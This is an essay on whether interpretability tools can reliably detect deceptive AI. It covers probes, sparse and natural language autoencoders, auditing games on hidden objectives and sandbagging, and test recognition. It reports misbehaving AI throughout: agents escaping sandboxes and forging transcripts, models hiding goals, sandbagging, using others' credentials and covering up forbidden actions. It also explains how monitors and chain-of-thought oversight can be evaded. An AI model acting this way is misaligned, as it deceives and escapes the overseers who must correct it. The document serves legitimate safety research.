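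A clean result should reassure people more when the method has a higher detection rate. Suppose they believe there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a method that never raises a false alarm finds nothing. The chance that the model is deceptive falls to about 0.1% if the method catches 99% of deceptive models, but only to about 5% if it catches half. A clean result can therefore be strong evidence, but only if people have good grounds for believing that the detection rate is high, and these are hard to get without knowing which models are actually deceptive.

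It also isn't clear what a complete search would look for, because a model may not need a "deception circuit" to deceive. It might have a general skill at predicting what readers will conclude, and another at choosing actions that serve its goals. Both are useful for honest work, such as explaining a difficult subject clearly. If the model's situation made deception useful, it could combine the same skills to mislead people, and no single step would look deceptive.

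Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by looking for lies instead of plans. If they could read what a model believes, they could flag every case in which it asserts something it believes to be false. An absence of lies would then be good evidence against strategic deception, even if nobody understood how the model made plans. But researchers would have to identify the model's beliefs reliably, and the method would still miss a model that misled people with carefully chosen truths, or one that deliberately did poor work and said nothing about it.

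One commenter argued that developers don't need to prove that deception is absent. He expects a capable model that is already close to having the right values either to help its developers give the next model better values or to pretend to help while preserving its own aims. Developers would then need to know only whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. This is a much easier task, but a falling measurement could mean either that each new model is more honest than the last or that each is better at hiding its deception.

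### How much of a model researchers must understand

Nanda asks whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. A reader answered that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could use that understanding to build a working system and run it in place of the original. The new system would leave out any deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1%, so nobody would have to find it. Ideally, the new system would be good enough to do research or supervise other models.

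Another commenter agreed in principle but said that, as far as he knew, no existing explanation covered more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. He cited "our discussion with Neel", probably the debate that ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) published as *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* If so, he was most likely Ryan Greenblatt or Buck Shlegeris, two researchers at Redwood Research who took the sceptical side. In the debate's opening statement, the sceptic argues that current work explains too little of what models do to be close to success, but accepts that nobody can be very confident that a new field will fail.

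The figures of 20% and 50% come from a method called causal scrubbing. Researchers take an explanation of part of a model and test how well the model performs when that part can use only the relationships the explanation names. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 4.0 when researchers scramble everything the part contributes. If the loss is 3.8 when they preserve only what the explanation says is important, the explanation has recovered 0.2 of the 1.0 increase, or 20%. The explanations they tested included one of how a model continues a repeated sequence and one of how a small model checks whether brackets are balanced.

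These percentages are hard to interpret, and one of the researchers who ran the tests later admitted that he didn't really know what they meant. An explanation that recovers 20% might be basically wrong, or basically right but missing many minor details. He thought the results were too low for anyone to be confident in the explanations, but possibly good enough for safety work. Tigges and colleagues' more recent results look better, but they measured something different in a different model.

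Even a score near 100% could hide the behaviour that matters, because the score is an average over ordinary inputs. For example, a model might act as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize power. The explanation "it acts as a helpful assistant" would predict its behaviour almost perfectly on any normal set of test questions, but would leave out its most dangerous behaviour. The usual reply is that a good explanation must describe how the model works, and that a deceptive model would probably think about its plan often enough for the plan to show. That seems plausible for a model that is always scheming, but much less so for one with a hidden fault that a rare phrase sets off.

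The reader's proposal avoids this problem because developers would run the system they had built from the explanation instead of the original model. But another participant in the thread doubted that researchers could keep the unwanted parts out. Sparse autoencoders pass on exact numerical values, which may carry information that the feature's name doesn't cover. Features may also mean something slightly different from what researchers believe. And thousands of rules that each make sense could combine to produce behavior that nobody expected. His main concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all, and he thought the idea might well help if they could.

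How much of a model researchers must understand also depends on the task. If they could identify the mechanisms a model uses to deceive, they might be able to audit it while understanding only a tiny fraction of it. One participant in the earlier discussions suggested 0.0001%. If their method had to keep working while developers trained the model further, researchers would need to understand far more, perhaps over 99.99%. Inspectors who must rule out every form of deception are much closer to this second case, because they don't know in advance which small fraction to examine.

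### What the forecast covers

Nanda limits his main conclusion to superintelligent systems and current research paradigms, but applies it to both tests before release and monitoring during use. When explaining his reasons, he goes further and suggests that human scientists will never make interpretability truly reliable, however much the field progresses. He calls this a very strong statement and says he is "not that confident" in it because forecasting research is so difficult.

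He also makes an exception for research by AI systems. He can't reason well about what would happen if huge numbers of human-level AIs worked on the problem, and he thinks such an effort is reasonably likely before superintelligence arrives. In his bet on the early 2030s, Amodei doesn't specify who will do the research. Both forecasts could therefore come true if human researchers failed to build a reliable scan and AI systems succeeded.

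By "high reliability", Nanda means "maybe 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome". He offers this figure tentatively in a footnote and says his argument doesn't depend on it. It can be read in two ways. If it applies only to systems that would otherwise cause a catastrophe, a safeguard may miss no more than one in 1,000 of them. If it applies to all systems, and one in 100 is dangerous, a safeguard could miss one dangerous system in ten and still meet the standard. His wording suggests the first, stricter reading. Anyone who used the figure for a real decision would have to say which reading they meant, since the permitted miss rates in this example differ by a factor of 100.

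### Today's models and much more capable ones

Most of Nanda's reasons describe weaknesses that the tools have whether or not a model is capable enough to exploit them, so these reasons don't depend on superintelligence. Several of the weaknesses would get worse as models become more capable.

| Reason for doubt | Models of 2026 | Superintelligent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tools miss or misread features | Applies | Applies unless the tools improve greatly |
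| No ground truth | Applies, though researchers can plant known faults for practice | Planted faults may look nothing like the real ones |
| Long tail of odd behaviours | Applies | Probably applies |
| Scale | Less serious than in 2025 | Depends on work by other AI systems |
| No proof of absence | Applies, though many decisions don't need proof | Applies, and an error could be irreversible |
| Deliberate concealment from the tools | Speculative | A central worry |

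Nanda expects early powerful systems, though still potentially very dangerous, to be far easier to evaluate and control than superintelligent ones, because people can hardly predict how something much smarter than they are would get around their plans. One reader replied that he could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, if it started without its queen, and that interpretability might give people a similar advantage over an AI.

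Others in the thread replied that Stockfish had learned to play normal chess, whereas a superintelligent system would know about the safeguards and could plan for them. They mentioned a version of the chess program Leela that its developers had trained to play without a queen. It reportedly reaches ratings of 2000 to 2700 depending on the time allowed, and the upper end is the level of a strong grandmaster. The example suggests that an opponent that has prepared for its handicap is much harder to beat than one that hasn't, though it doesn't settle how large an advantage people would need.

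Nanda's doubts about detection also apply to models well short of superintelligence. When a reader mentioned a deception probe reported to be 95% to 99% accurate, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. He thought probes might reach that level on a model that researchers had studied closely, in a setting where the researchers had a reasonable way to check the answers. A state inspecting a rival's newest model would rarely have studied it closely or have a reasonable way to check what the probe reported.

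## The case for using partial evidence without expecting certainty

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though nobody knows how reliable interpretability will become. Many researchers therefore treat interpretability as one source of evidence among several. They ask whether a method catches problems that other methods miss, and don't expect it to explain a whole model or rule out deception. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly adopted this position in December 2025, seven months after Nanda argued that interpretability wouldn't reliably find deceptive AI. Anthropic's team moved much closer to this position during 2026.

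### What Google DeepMind's team gave up

Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but they were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as that of agents working in complex environments with long chains of thought.

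They list several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders still make significant errors when they reconstruct activations, and these errors show no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts can compensate, which makes the result misleading. And an agent that uses outside tools and responds to the results follows a far more complicated procedure than a model that answers a single question.

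The team now regards trying to understand models completely as one bet among several. It didn't conclude that this is impossible, but it thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good by working on practical safety tasks. One example that influenced it was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers made the model less able to recognize tests by using a direction they had found from a single pair of prompts, although they understood little else about what the model was doing.

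The team measures its progress with proxy tasks. Researchers start from something they want to be able to do with future models, such as stopping them from behaving differently in tests. They can't experiment on models that don't exist yet, so they look for an objective task on a current model, such as suppressing this behaviour in one that already has it. Another proxy task is an auditing game like the one Amodei cited, in which the planted flaw is a hidden goal. Researchers try simple methods first, such as reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and develop something more complicated only if these fail.

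A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and his colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly thinks "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but fail on strategic deception. Even a good proxy task mainly helps researchers compare methods, which is enough for a developer choosing between tools. An inspector needs to know how often the better method would fail on a new model, and the proxy task provides much less information about that.

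### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The team learned the value of proxy tasks from its research on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers first tried to make autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately from a small number of features. Their scores improved, but they didn't know how much a given error mattered for anything they wanted to do. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

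Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether autoencoders could help with a practical task, detecting users who were asking a model for something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, and trained detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The researchers then tried the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that they had kept out of training.

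The detectors that used autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes on these unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected them to do better, because an ordinary probe can use every number in the activations and so might pick up coincidences in the training examples. A detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so. The scores in the table are the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one.

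| What the detector reads | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Much worse than the activations | Worse, though close in the best cases |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the activations |
| Activations rebuilt by the autoencoder | Lower by about 0.002 | Lower by 0.048 |

The last row helps to explain the result. The researchers trained the same kind of probe on real activations and on rebuilt ones, so the drop in its score must come from the rebuilding. The autoencoder apparently lost information about harmful intent that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between the autoencoders and the ordinary probe.

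A score of 0.999 is impressive, but harmful requests, like the harmful text that Shone and Dunlap studied, are easier to detect than deception. The result is a good reason to monitor requests with simple probes, which take little compute, but only weak evidence that such probes would reveal a model's own plans. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, also found that ordinary probes detected deceptive behaviour better than autoencoder probes did.

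*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on a wide variety of datasets. Autoencoders occasionally performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a group of simpler methods didn't consistently improve the group's performance. The forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once researchers looked hard for a strong method to compare them with.

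DeepMind's team cut back its research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, but it didn't call them useless. Nanda said in his talk that they do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to find, but are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of. In an early version of the harmful-request experiment, for example, one of the best features for separating the two sets of prompts turned out to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. If the researchers hadn't corrected the data, the ordinary probe might have learned the same shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws.

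Anthropic has continued to develop the technique, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) from June include a new variant called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders. Such tools could still appeal to an inspector worried about faults nobody has thought of.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year, it had turned towards research that it expected to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

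Most of Lindsey's reasons are practical. Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what a model's developers intend), to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will affect later models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators want to know what the model was thinking and what in its situation influenced it.

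Nanda had made a similar argument a year earlier. Suppose a developer catches a model putting a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might have been confused, and Nanda doubts people would respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Partial evidence is especially useful here because the investigators already know something went wrong and where to look.

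The change makes the easier reading of Anthropic's 2027 goal more plausible. A tool could detect most problems without anyone understanding the whole model, and a team that builds monitors directly will probably have useful ones sooner than one that must first map every part of a network. But the timing is tight, because six to 18 months after the update is June 2027 to June 2028. Some of the research could produce useful results before the end of 2027 and some after.

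The change casts more doubt on the goal in its harder reading, which includes rare and serious faults such as deception, and on Amodei's bet on a true MRI for AI by the early 2030s. He based his confidence on the progress from neurons to features to circuits, but the team following this route has now turned much of its effort elsewhere. Lindsey mentions neither the 2027 goal nor any detection rate in the paragraph announcing the shift, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Anthropic still expects to meet the goal, or what result would count as meeting it.

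Full understanding may still be possible. The team's priorities had been changing for most of the year before Cammarata argued in October that most neurons have one main job. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz weighed the reactions to that argument. He thought it made some tasks easier but didn't mean that researchers would soon solve interpretability.

### The decline in what written reasoning reveals

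Lindsey also worries that developers will learn less from a model's chain of thought. They rely on it because it is easy to read and often informative, but a monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

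Nanda expected in 2025 that models would still have to write down intermediate steps on the hardest tasks. That may remain true, but as models get better at unwritten reasoning, they will be able to do harder tasks, including some that could be dangerous, without writing anything revealing. The findings show only that a model would have less need to write down its plans, not that any model is using unwritten reasoning to hide them.

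Written reasoning can still be very useful. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their restricted environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that the chain-of-thought monitor it deployed after the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

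The incident also shows how written evidence can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' transcripts and found that the agents had done extensive research on how to forge, edit or delete transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful forgeries. These were all small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones. It also couldn't question the main model involved. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none. He accepts that this omission wasn't only a matter of choice, because the tools for studying a model's internal workings in such an episode are still at an early stage.

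Developers can try to slow the decline in monitorability. Anthropic now assesses how major algorithmic advances would affect monitorability before it uses them in training, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026). However, if a new method makes models both more capable and harder to monitor, a company that rejects it may fall behind a rival that adopts it.

### How OpenAI measures alignment

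In December 2026, OpenAI described how it measures alignment, meaning how far people can trust a model to behave as intended. It runs fixed tests for known faults, such as getting around restrictions or misleading users about obstacles, and watches what models do during training and real use. It also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user.

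All three are black-box methods. The body of the account doesn't mention activations or interpretability, though OpenAI adds that it bases decisions about its models on a broader range of evidence, including controlled experiments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), another post by Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors. Researchers from one of them, Goodfire, will soon analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

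Evaluation awareness also affects the tests that OpenAI designed to be more realistic than its fixed ones. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them while another AI system imitates the tools the model tries to use. Inconsistencies in the imitation can reveal that the tools aren't real, so a model that behaves well whenever it notices something artificial could pass both kinds of test.

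OpenAI's own data on this problem are mixed. In a recent study of models that often engaged in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how they are being assessed), the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so test results can evidently remain useful for comparing models even when the models recognise the tests. However, the study looked at how models respond to warnings, and a model with a secret aim would have a stronger reason to behave differently when it thought nobody was testing it.

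### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose a developer has two checks, and each misses 20% of problems. The share that both miss is 20% multiplied by the chance that the second check misses a problem the first missed. If their errors are independent, that chance is also 20%, so together they miss 4% of problems. If they miss exactly the same problems, the pair still misses 20%. If they miss entirely different problems, the pair misses none.

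The separate miss rates therefore don't determine the combined rate. If *r* is the correlation between the two checks' misses (0 if independent, 1 if identical), the share of cases that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*r*. Even a correlation of 0.25 doubles that share from 4% to 8%.

Adding more checks helps a great deal if they are independent, but much less if they all miss even a small share of the same problems. In the middle column of the table, every check misses the same 5% of problems, and the checks err independently on the rest. Each check still misses 20% of problems overall.

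| Number of checks | Independent errors | 5% of problems evade every check | Same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 20% |

Nanda tentatively described high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Five independent checks would reach that level, but no number of checks would if they all shared a blind spot that kept the miss rate from falling below 5%.

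More checks also bring more false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 5% of sound models, a developer that investigates every alarm will investigate 9.75% of sound models. With five such checks, it will investigate about 23%. If the developer acted only when both of two checks flagged a model, false alarms would fall to 0.25%, but the miss rate would rise to 36%, because a problem would escape if either check missed it.

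In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used independent methods to confirm findings from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the problems they report more believable. But an auditor who dismissed everything that other methods couldn't confirm would lose the main benefit of a tool that finds what those methods miss.

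Developers can reduce overlap by choosing checks that fail for different reasons. A chain-of-thought monitor fails when a model doesn't write its reasoning down. A probe doesn't depend on the writing, but it may fail when the activations are unlike those in its training examples. These two checks therefore seem likely to miss different problems. Still, a method can work differently from others and add nothing, as Kantamneni and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders. Training can also make checks overlap. If researchers train a probe on examples that an AI judge labelled from transcripts, the probe may learn to miss the same lies as the judge.

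### Whether weak checks can amount to assurance

Critics object that a collection of weak checks may never justify confidence that a model is safe. In the comments on the DeepMind post, a participant whom others call Richard complained that whole areas of AI safety research aim only for small improvements and aren't trying to solve misalignment. He later clarified that he mainly meant other kinds of work, which he considers less principled than pragmatic interpretability. But he doubts that people can choose important research by its expected usefulness, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

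The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that pursuing practical targets can draw researchers away from understanding models. Interpretability methods take more resources than black-box ones, and researchers who judge both by the same results will keep whatever scores best, whether or not it explains anything. If so, the field could build many effective detectors without learning what kind of problem they all miss, and adding more of these detectors wouldn't help catch it.

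Others in the same discussion replied that most progress in the world comes from gradual improvements. One of them doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thinks gradual methods can greatly reduce the risk. DeepMind's team adds that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, if researchers think they know why a model deceived its user, they can look for a small change to the prompt that should stop the deception, then test whether it does.

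Imperfect checks are worth using because companies are already training and deploying models, and a check that catches 80% of problems is much better than none. If a model has 100 faults, two such checks will normally leave between 4 and 20 of them. Even with 20 left, the developer is better off than with no checks.

This argument is less convincing for assurance, which depends on knowing how often both checks miss the same faults. Researchers could plant faults in a model and count how many escape both checks, but a deceptive model may not behave like the planted examples. It might recognise several checks and adapt to all of them, so the checks could be most likely to fail together on the fault that a rival state would fear most.

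## What the tools have found in tests and in released models

Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether interpretability can find problems that investigators don't already know about. Auditing games can test this because the people who planted the problem know the right answer, whereas nobody knows it in an audit of a real model.

### A hidden objective and the data behind it

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes an auditing game. The target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim was to do whatever reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, would score highly. Its training texts included invented documents about a University of Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly shared. They ranged from harmless ones, such as liking chocolate in recipes, to dangerous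 ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

An auditor can easily notice chocolate in odd places in a model's answers, but finding the single reason behind dozens of such oddities is much harder. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that tried found the reason.

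Interpretability was only partly responsible for the success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the same model, write that earlier successes relied crucially on access to its training data. They describe a follow-up in which AI agents replaced the human teams. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target model's own data, but failed with one trained on data that excluded the documents about the Oxford paper. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

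This still helps a developer, who has the training data. But a real fault may not come from any document that explains it, and a state inspecting a rival's model might get the weights without the data.

### Models that hide their abilities

The UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI ran a harder game about sandbagging, where a model conceals its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team of three or four people trained five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any of the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

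A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, use probes for deception and compare the models with a weaker one that it knew to be sound. It classified one of the five models correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three sound models as sandbaggers.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. This time it classified two of the five models correctly. Labelling every model a sandbagger would also have given two correct answers, and labelling none of them sandbaggers would have given three.

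The probes did better than the black-box methods. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many different tests, whereas the black-box methods had trouble with models that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model's answers. But the distracting habits also set off the probes. The blue team found the results hard to check, so it relied too much on the transcripts.

The most effective way to detect sandbagging was to train each model on a single correct answer and see whether its score jumped. This method requires access to the weights but doesn't reveal what the model was computing. It also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, causing false alarms.

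In an earlier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort to deceive, black-box methods mostly worked, though one sandbagging model went undetected. The difference suggests that a method's results against an easy opponent are a poor guide to how it will do against a determined one. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. They also tried sparse autoencoders and other probes after the game, and some showed promise, but by then the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging.

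### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench allows a larger comparison, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of passing off hard-coded answers as working programs. They planted each behaviour in four models, each trained in a different way. The models learned the behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then had either milder or stronger training not to confess to it.

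The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent could use besides conversation | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
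| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied inputs | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's answer begins, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The honesty tool did the most harm, because models adjusted with it often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

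Some gains were much larger than the average. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by talking to the model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 runs, because features for AI governance led it to ask about policy. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. Two of the black-box tools with helpers each led to success in 15, so the evidence could also be found without examining the model's internals.

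Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped with this model. When the agent had the model write users' messages, it made up users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigated further.

The low scores partly reflect the agent's weakness as an investigator. On the model that hard-coded answers, the autoencoder showed features for the input formats used in programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A better investigator might have recognised the clue. On the other hand, ten guesses per run is generous, and the agent knew that every model had something to find. The benchmark included no sound models, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

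### How natural language autoencoders work

The autoencoders in these tests produce lists of features, which someone then has to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which produce text instead. Researchers feed an activation from the target model to a verbaliser, a copy of that model adapted to write short descriptions of activations. A reconstructor, another copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, then turns the description back into an activation, with no other input.

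Nobody knows what an activation really represents, so the researchers can't grade a description directly. They grade the round trip. If *h* is the original activation, *V*(*h*) the description and *R* the reconstructor, training reduces the average value of

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The idea is that a description that allows an accurate reconstruction must have captured much of what was in the activation.

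This objective doesn't require the text to make sense, and an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be attending to at a given point in a text. They then train the two parts together on the round trip, with a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable.

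Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score reconstruction on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means a perfect match. The first stage reaches about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions therefore do not explain 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations. That remainder could be unimportant detail or include something an auditor needs to know.

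### The hidden objective without the training data

The researchers tested the new tool on the model with the invented Oxford paper. They trained the autoencoder on general text that contained none of the incriminating documents. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the audit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent, using the tool but without access to the target's training data, found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

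In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the descriptions, some of which called this a known bias of reward models. This is good evidence that a tool can extract a reason that the model has learned to conceal, but the success rate is low. If ten audits were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, there would be a 72% chance that at least one succeeded, but someone would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

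The researchers also had an advantage over an ordinary auditor because they read the layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor who didn't already know what to look for wouldn't know which layer to read, and would have to use several autoencoders or risk choosing the wrong layer.

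Scoring was another difficulty. The researchers thought an earlier marking scheme gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to credit it. They calibrated the new scheme against 22 reports they had marked by hand, then applied it unchanged to every run. This procedure is reasonable, but the scores can't safely be compared with those from earlier studies.

When agents could search only the early training texts, a simple search for "reward model" often found the fictional paper almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder did help agents that could search all the training data. These agents did worse because they looked mainly in the later stages of training, where they expected faults to come from.

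### False statements and private codes

Natural language autoencoders often produce descriptions that contain made-up information. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that these descriptions are right about general topics around 64% of the time, but about specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. For example, the description of a text about Korean history may mention a source the text never cites.

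An auditor can catch these errors by checking the text, but claims about what a model is thinking can't be checked this way, and their error rate could be higher or lower. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, since true claims recur more often. They also deleted individual claims to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

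Because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they might also develop a private code, in which a false phrase carries information that only the reconstructor can use. Anthropic's researchers tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the exact wording didn't seem to matter much.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more troubling result from an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. Pairs trained in the standard way consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. The two findings may be compatible, because a paraphrase of a false statement keeps the falsehood and could carry the same signal. Anthropic's test would detect a code hidden in word order or word choice, but might miss one hidden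 in the meaning.

Accurate reconstruction also doesn't prove that a description is informative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independently developed version of the method. Its descriptions could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description may therefore identify an activation without conveying much about what it represents.

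*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that these tools use the activation. Some critics suspect that they merely guess at the text the model is reading. Researchers gave identical text to three copies of a model, each of which kept a different word secret. The verbaliser's answers differed between the copies, which would not have been possible from the text alone. It had also never trained on any of the copies. This matters because an auditor will often receive a modified version of a model, and training a new autoencoder for each version would cost more than the audit.

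*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of the modified copy and describes the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. A single word is much simpler to find than a plan, but the method needs no prior guess about what the extra training changed.

### Recognising a test without saying so

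The strongest case for natural language autoencoders comes from detecting evaluation awareness, which the investigators had not planted in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of abilities. They used the autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if a grading model found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions.

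By this measure, test recognition exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. Stated recognition exceeded 5% in only one evaluation, which tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Anthropic reports internal signs of recognition in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common test of programming ability. In real conversations that users had allowed the company to use for training, the figure was below 1%.

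Results just above the 5% dividing line could be noise, but a result of 26% is much harder to dismiss. A response has 50 chances to trigger the measure, so if the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, with errors independent of one another, it would flag about 4.9% of responses that showed no awareness. The researchers estimated the background rate from real coding sessions inside Anthropic, where the measure flagged 2 of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. With a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

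Better evidence comes from experiments that should change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. When the researchers adjusted its activations towards or away from recognising tests, the measure rose or fell as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed level in each. The measure evidently tracks something real, but the researchers warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

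In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than the autoencoder detected this suspicion, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample from a response of several thousand. But even next to the words stating the suspicion, the autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention it.

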